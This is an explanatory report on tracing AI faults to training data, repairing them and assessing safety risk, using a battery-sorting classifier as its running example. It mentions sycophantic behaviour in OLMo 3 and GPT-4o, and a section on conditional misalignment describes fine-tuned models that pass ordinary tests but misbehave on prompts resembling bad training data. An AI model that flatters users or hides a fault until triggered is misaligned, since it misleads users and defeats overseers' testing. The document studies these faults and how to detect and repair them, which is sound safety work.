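Finding the cause of a particular output is a different task from predicting the effect of random deletions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well methods find such causes. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the full model had learned it, they checked how many of the ten sentences each method ranked as most influential came from the removed set. The best method scored up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but no method exceeded 35% for facts. When a model had learned that Paris is the capital of France, most of the top sentences mentioned only Paris or only France.

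Tracing what a model learned back to its training documents is harder when many documents repeat the same lesson, as they in effect do when a labelling mistake is consistent. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. They counted how many of a fact's N documents were among the N that each attribution method ranked highest. A method called TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, but fewer than 10% when each had fifty. A second method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%.

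The standard loss function caused part of the problem because it gives each word a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. A word predicted with 99% confidence has a fiftieth of the weight of one predicted with 50% confidence, so the words that state a well-learned fact barely affect the calculation. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential words, which raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On an older benchmark of real facts, they removed the top-ranked documents and retrained. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on those facts by 40% with the corrected loss, compared with 8% before the correction. The main set of experiments took about 2,400 hours of GPU time.

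Keyword search did well in both studies. It found one of Sindlinger and colleagues' grammatical patterns perfectly, and it handled most of Yu and colleagues' invented facts because the names in them were distinctive. Engineers should probably try it first, as OpenAI did when it searched its training data for mentions of goblins. It works less well when the wording doesn't reveal the fault. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, and the best attribution methods clearly beat keyword search.

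Jiao and colleagues also hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. With a small model, the attribution method LESS scored 0.70, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When the harmless set included safe refusals of similar requests, the score fell to 0.52, because LESS confused examples that shared a style. A classifier built to recognise unsafe text fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. If engineers can already describe the bad examples, a detector for them may be more useful than tracing the model's behaviour to its training data.

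### Deleting and correcting examples

Even a good ranking does not guarantee that deletion will help. Blank and colleagues applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to sycophancy in OLMo 3, but removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce it. The sycophancy came from so much of the dataset that a random 75,000 pairs were enough to teach it in full, so it would remain even if more than 70% of the dataset were deleted. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similar results for other broad behaviours. Removing fine-tuning examples selected by probes or a language model often helped less than removing examples at random.

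Correcting examples seems to work better than removing them. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the top-ranked pairs, the harmful behaviour fell by 78%, compared with 63% when they removed the pairs. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence estimates to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models, looking for examples that affected whether a model admits it cannot answer. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour consistently, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

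Reversing faulty examples can reduce a fault more than deleting them, because the reversed examples push the model the other way. Suppose 100 examples each push a model equally hard towards a fault, and engineers find 40 of them. Deleting the 40 leaves 60 still pushing towards the fault, while reversing them leaves a net push of 60 − 40 = 20. However, a successful reversal is weaker evidence than a successful deletion that those examples caused the fault, because new training examples can change a behaviour whatever produced it. Reversing a correct example by mistake also creates a wrong label, whereas deleting it only loses some information.

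### Comparing the repairs

Retraining on corrected data takes time, and users may be running into the fault every day, so developers often start with a quicker measure. The times below are rough figures for a large language model.

| Repair | Time | What happens to the fault | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt patch | Hours | Stays in the weights, and returns without the instruction | Can change unrelated answers |
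| Output filter | Days | Stays in the weights, and gets past the filter in unfamiliar forms | Blocks some good answers |
| Rollback | Hours to a day | Goes, if the older version never had it | Loses the newer version's improvements |
| Fine-tuning | Days | May go, or may only stop showing in ordinary use | Can disturb other behaviour |
| Unlearning | Days or weeks | Should weaken, but is hard to prove gone | Can damage related knowledge |
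| Retraining on corrected data | Weeks or months | Goes, if the correction covers its whole source | Can introduce new faults, so everything needs testing again |

OpenAI's treatment of the goblins illustrates the first row. For users who want the goblins back, OpenAI published a command that starts its programming agent without the instruction that suppresses them.

An output filter can block more good answers than faulty ones when the fault is rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is faulty, and a filter catches 90% of faulty answers and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it blocks 90 faulty ones and 999 good ones. Blocking that many good answers may be acceptable if a person reviews what the filter blocks, or if a faulty answer could start a fire.

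Developers can roll back a faulty model only if they have an earlier version without the fault. OpenAI had one when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o, but the grading error in Claude Mythos Preview's training had also affected two earlier models. Old training data can also bring the fault back unless developers restore or clean it.

Unlearning tries to change a model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Even perfect unlearning is limited by how complete the list of examples is. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and in many cases without those that mentioned either half. Accuracy on such facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. The search may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers from related text. Perfectly unlearning the same sentences would therefore have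 left most of the correct answers in place.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a fault or covers it

Fine-tuning a faulty model on good examples takes less compute than retraining it, but the repaired model may do well on every standard test and still have the fault. *Conditional misalignment* examines models that misbehave widely after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. It tests the effects of mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and adding training instructions meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. Each could produce a model that looked sound in ordinary tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

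The two-weight model used for the goblins shows how this can happen. Let the log-odds of misbehaving be b + cz, where z is 1 if the prompt resembles the bad data and 0 otherwise. Suppose b starts at −5 and c at 0, so the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time. Training on the bad examples, which all have z = 1, raises both weights by 4. The model now misbehaves on 27% of ordinary prompts and 95% of those that resemble the bad data. Developers then fine-tune on ordinary prompts until b is back at −5. The rate on ordinary prompts returns to 0.7%, but c is still 4, so the rate on prompts that resemble the bad data falls only to 27%.

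A test of the repair should therefore include prompts like the data that caused the fault, which is another reason to keep those data. Fine-tuning does not have to merely cover the fault, since examples with z = 1 would have lowered c as well. For the battery classifier, this means fine-tuning on correctly labelled lithium AA cells as well as a better general mix of batteries.

*DebugLM* (2026) proposes preparing for such repairs during training. Its developers train a model to name the dataset behind an answer, and to refuse a question when a control tag names the dataset that the question draws on. They can then block answers based on a bad source without retraining the model. The refusal hides the fault but leaves it in the weights, and the method works only if the source had its own tag when training began.

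### Monitoring when the true answers arrive late

After a repair, the plant still has to find out whether it worked on the belt. Workers who empty the lithium bin will notice alkaline cells in it, but nobody looks through the batteries that go to the shredder. Lithium cells sent there are the more serious error, and the only direct way to check for them is to inspect a random sample of those batteries.

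With the original fault, about one in 320 batteries going to the shredder was a lithium AA cell. If inspectors check 200 batteries a day, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these cells within five days. The shredder receives 40 of them in an eight-hour day, so 200 reach it in those five days. If the inspectors must send the batteries to a laboratory that takes 30 days to reply, 1,400 reach it before the results arrive. The delay lets through far more lithium cells than the small sample does, so the plant would gain more from a faster laboratory than from more inspectors.

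Late reports also distort error rates. Suppose householders report 10% of the disposal chatbot's wrong answers within a week and 50% within eight weeks. Answers from a week ago will then appear to have one-fifth the error rate of answers from eight weeks ago, even if the chatbot has not changed. A fair comparison counts only reports that arrive within the same number of days after each answer.

Engineers can run some checks without knowing the true answers. They can monitor the mix of inputs and outputs, though the original fault would hardly have shown up there. They learn more by running the old and repaired classifiers on the same batteries. If the two disagree on 1% of them, that is 160 batteries a day, few enough for a person to check them all. Forty should be the lithium AA cells that the repair was meant to catch, and the other 120 would show what else the retraining had changed. The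 comparison would miss any battery that both versions get wrong, so the plant would have to keep sampling what goes into the shredder.

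## Assessing the risk before a system is used

An assessor who has to approve the battery classifier before it is used on the belt has no data on failures in service, and even a perfect test result supports only a modest claim about the failure rate. The assessor therefore also has to judge the pipeline that produced the classifier.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats safety risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It defines a system as safe if this risk is below the level society tolerates in the setting where the system is used. The report covers physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids, and does not focus on chatbots.

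### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing what could go wrong with a product or process before it does. A team takes each step in turn and names the ways it could fail, called failure modes. The team then scores each mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. A high detection score means the existing checks would probably miss the problem. The National Academies note that machine learning researchers do not generally use this method.

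At the battery plant, one row of the analysis might look like this:

| Entry | Labelling of the photographs |
|---|---|
| Function | Give each battery its true chemistry as a label |
| Failure mode | Lithium AA cells get the label "alkaline" |
| Effect | The cells reach the shredder and may start a fire |
| Severity | 9 |
| Cause | Labellers go by shape and do not read the wrapper |
| Occurrence | 6 |
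| Existing checks | A second labeller repeats 5% of the work; a held-out test |
| Detection | 9 |

The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, here 9 × 6 × 9 = 486 out of a possible 1,000, and deals with the problems with the highest numbers first. If it tells the labellers to read every wrapper and pays a battery dealer to relabel a sample of AA cells, it might lower occurrence to 2 and detection to 3, for a new risk priority number of 54. Severity stays at 9 because a lithium cell that reaches the shredder is as dangerous as before.

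The detection score is easy to get wrong. Neither of the two existing checks would catch this mistake, because the second labeller had the same training as the first and the test set has the same labels. A team that only counted the checks might score detection as 3, which would lower the original total to 162.

Occurrence is awkward to score for any systematic fault. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the labellers label by shape, and that one battery in 400 is a lithium AA cell. On average, that makes one failure per 4,000 batteries, or one every two hours, but the actual rate will be either five failures an hour or none. The average may be good enough for ranking, but watching the labellers work for an hour would be more useful.

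The team can also score only the faults it thinks of. If nobody on the team knows that lithium AA cells exist, the analysis will have no row for them. *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, proposes extending FMEA to data quality, so that a team considers how each kind of shortcoming could lead to a failure. It describes six measures, each scored from 0 to 1: consistent representation, completeness, input accuracy, label accuracy, uniqueness and class balance.

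These measures would prompt the plant's team to consider wrong labels, but the team might find the scores too reassuring. With one battery in 400 mislabelled, label accuracy is 0.9975, and the team could calculate that figure only if it already knew the true labels. Werner and colleagues also stress that the harm from poor data depends on the task. They suggest degrading the data by a known amount to see how the system responds.

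### The problem with multiplying ranks

The three scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. John Bowles, a reliability engineer, made this criticism in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2003).

Suppose the plant expects a fire every five years, at a cost of $2 million, and a jam in the sorting arm every working day, at a cost of $500. The team scores the fire 9 for severity and 3 for occurrence, and the jam 4 and 7. If both have a detection score of 4, the risk priority numbers are

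fire: 9 × 3 × 4 = 108,

jam: 4 × 7 × 4 = 112,

so the team deals with the jam first. But the expected cost is $400,000 a year for the fire and, with 250 working days, $125,000 for the jam. Multiplying costs by frequencies makes sense because both have units and a true zero. Ranks have neither, so a team that numbered its severity levels differently, while keeping them in the same order, could reverse the result.

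Different faults also often get the same number. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores have only 120 different products. For example, 10 × 3 × 2 and 2 × 5 × 6 both equal 60.

Defenders of the method reply that the number only sets the order of discussion, and that a sensible team acts on any severity of 9 or 10 whatever the number is. In 2019, the car industry bodies AIAG, in the United States, and VDA, in Germany, replaced the multiplication in their joint handbook with a table that gives each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority for action. The table puts the most weight on severity. The labelling fault has high priority in it whether its detection score is 9 or 3, so the team's mistake about the second labeller would do less harm.

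The table avoids arithmetic on ranks, but assessors must still judge where to set its boundaries. Expected cost has a sounder scale, but it requires failure rates that assessors usually lack before a system is in use. As a compromise for classifiers, Werner and colleagues propose a "safety score" that weights each kind of right and wrong answer by its cost. They suggest basing the weights on the hazard categories in military standards to make them less subjective, although this again means assigning numbers to ranked categories.

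### The US Army's wheel and scorecard

The US Army's DEVCOM Analysis Center, which analyses the reliability of military equipment, has built two tools to help assessors think of failures and check a developer's work (Bond, 2025). One is an interactive "failure mode wheel" that lists 31 ways an AI system can fail. The centre intends to keep updating it, and wants programme managers, developers and users to consult it early in a project. A list like this could help an FMEA team identify failures it would otherwise miss.

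The other tool is a reliability scorecard, which the centre adapted from its assessments of conventional equipment. It covers factors such as data quality, model selection and configuration management (tracking the versions of everything in a system).

More detail is public about the conventional scorecard, which has 32 elements in eight categories, including design, testing and supply chain (Goldman, 2024, *U.S. Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM) Analysis Center (DAC) RelTools Dashboard*). The user rates each element as not achieved, partially achieved, fully achieved or not applicable, and a spreadsheet summarises the ratings. A CSIAC webinar abstract describes a similar approach for AI, in which an evaluator compares the developer's planned and completed activities with a list of good engineering practices.

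Such a scorecard records what developers did, which is easier to find out in advance than how often their system will fail. The battery plant could truthfully report that a second person checks its labels and get full marks for that element.

No public evidence shows that the AI tools predict failures. Mortin (2026) writes in *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* that the Army's scorecards are based on leading practices from industry, government and academia, and that the scorecards substantially reduce risk. But neither Mortin nor Bond gives any figures on whether systems with better scores failed less often in the field. This evidence matters more because Mortin recommends the scorecards to programmes that are speeding up and cutting back on full-system tests.

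Outsiders cannot easily test whether the scores predict failure. According to *Center for Reliability Growth* (Bond, 2022), the Army gives the tools only to US government organisations and their contractors, and may refuse requests. Even with access, a researcher would need many fielded systems. For example, if two of ten systems with good scores failed and five of ten with poor scores did, a difference at least that large in the same direction would occur about 17% of the time even if the scores were unrelated to failure.

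*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* is a publicly available alternative to the wheel. It sorts failures into 11 layers, from hardware to groups of agents. The data layer includes mislabelled data, integration errors and unreliable synthetic data. Mortin also recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in the interactions between parts, even when no part has failed.

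### A safety argument for learned components

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out AMLAS, the University of York's version for machine learning. AMLAS has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers gather evidence and use it to complete a template argument. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service, so it suits the battery classifier better than the disposal chatbot.

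The plant's developers would begin with the hazard, a lithium battery in the shredder, and work out what the classifier must do to prevent it. They might require it to miss no more than one lithium battery in 10,000, for every size on sale and in the lighting above the belt. From this they would derive requirements for the data, which AMLAS groups under four headings:

- Relevance: the photographs resemble what the camera will see in service.
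- Completeness: they cover the sizes, brands and states of wear that the plant will receive.
- Accuracy: the labels and other recorded facts are correct.
- Balance: the developers can justify the number of examples of each kind.

The developers must also explain why meeting these data requirements would make the classifier safe enough. They need three separate datasets: one for training, one for testing the model as they improve it, and one for final verification, which they do not see during development.

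The evidence about the data includes a log of how people collected and processed it, and the results of checks against each requirement. For training, developers record the model type and settings they chose, their reasons, and their internal test results. A log of library versions and batch settings could later help engineers find a bug such as the averaging error, but it would not reveal it by itself. Verification then adds test results for each safety requirement.

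Whether AMLAS would have caught the mislabelled AA cells depends on how closely a reviewer examined the accuracy claim. The developers could cite as evidence that their two labellers agreed. A reviewer would find the fault by asking how either labeller would recognise a lithium AA cell, but not by only confirming that the records existed.

The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify the system using its own data and its own list of what the data must cover. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a good sign. At the plant, a second team might expose the gap by listing battery chemistry as something that varies within each size. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the teams learned about batteries from the same manual.

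Some assumptions cannot be checked before a system is used. For example, a classifier may need to detect when a battery is unlike anything in its training data, but developers can test this only on unfamiliar batteries they already have. The National Academies point out that relying on such a test means assuming that these batteries are typical of the new ones still to come.

### What standards and the law require

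AMLAS is voluntary guidance. Developers may also have to follow standards or laws, and the four main documents differ considerably in what they demand and how binding they are:

| Document | What it asks of data | What it asks of training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 | A managed process for data quality, with measures and reporting | Little beyond the quality of the data | Voluntary standard, published in parts from 2024 |
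| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, with no binding requirements | Guidance, with no binding requirements | Technical report, published January 2024; a follow-on specification is in draft |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Quality and completeness, as part of a safety argument | Safety requirements, verification and evidence for AI in road vehicles | Voluntary specification, published December 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Data governance, and relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Nothing directly; other articles cover accuracy and risk management | Law, but the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028 |

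ISO/IEC 5259 deals most directly with data. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2024) sets out data quality measures and guidance on reporting them. Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives requirements for managing data quality but does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics. The standard can therefore suit any organisation, but the plant must decide how many wrong labels are too many. Part 5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) covers how an organisation's leaders should oversee data quality. Europe adopted the first two parts as European standards in 2025. Following them is not yet enough to show that a company satisfies the AI Act, because the European Commission must first list a standard for that purpose.

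ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. If the battery plant relied on a scale to stop lithium AA cells that the classifier had missed, the scale would be a conventional safety function. Because it is a technical report, TR 5469 provides information for engineers but sets no requirements. The National Academies expect its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements and become a foundation for later standards in many industries. ISO/IEC is still developing TS 22440 and closed a round of comments on a draft of Part 3, which gives examples, in April 2026.

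ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for road vehicles, covers a wider range of failures, including inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors (ISO, 2024). Both a mislabelled road sign and a bug in the training code therefore seem to fall within its scope. It covers machine learning in general and does not focus on particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to manage how they choose, collect, label and clean their data, to examine the data for bias, and to identify gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system.

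If Article 10 covered the battery classifier, the plant's operator could point out that 99.75% of its labels were right. A regulator could answer that every label for lithium AA cells was wrong and that reading the wrappers would have been easy. The article sets no numerical limit on label errors that would decide between these arguments.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

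### Whether process rules only certify paperwork

One reason to assess the process used to build a system is that testing the finished system has limits. The National Academies compare a common requirement for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion, with the 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet of a leading image classifier from 2019, which was allowed five guesses per picture. They conclude that machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap, so engineers have to understand how machine learning components fail and add safeguards elsewhere in the system. Listing how each step of the building process could fail is a good way to decide where the safeguards should go.

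Commercial aviation, which has strict rules for development, is the most encouraging precedent. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jets in 2022 so low that a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. But rules about process explain only part of this record, because aviation has also had decades of accident investigations, and programmers have written most of its software line by line.

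Critics argue that process rules reward good records more than good systems. The strength of this objection depends on how often assessors pass faulty pipelines. Suppose one pipeline in five has a serious fault, and assessors pass 95% of the sound ones. If they only read documents, and so also pass 70% of the faulty ones, a pipeline that passes still has about a 16% chance of a serious fault, down from 20%. If they relabel a sample of the data themselves and pass only 10% of the faulty ones, the chance falls to about 3%. A buyer would therefore learn little from a certificate based only on documents, and much more from one based on relabelling.

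The National Academies value standards and formal safety processes but find that government guidance alone cannot meet the needs of safety-critical systems. They want manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used. For a self-driving car, this could include something like a driving test, with scenarios that experts keep changing so that developers cannot prepare for particular ones. These recommendations are a committee's judgement, since nobody has yet compared the failure rates of learned systems developed under different rules.

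Assessors can also make a process less dependent on paperwork by requiring tests that try to prove the developers wrong. SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US defence research network, calls for tests that deliberately search for violations of safety assumptions. Werner and colleagues describe one such search in a simulation where a neural network steers a car that follows another. A program tried different manoeuvres for the lead car and found some that made the following car hit it and others that made the following car leave the road. Another search, for needless turns, found only situations that could not arise in the simulation. A simulator can detect a collision, but someone would still have to read the wrappers to find the battery classifier's failures.

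The National Academies also want companies to report crashes and near misses to an independent body that would analyse the causes. They want processes that force companies to correct systems already in use. If the independent body also recorded which assessments each system had passed, assessors could begin to learn how often systems with faulty pipelines pass them.
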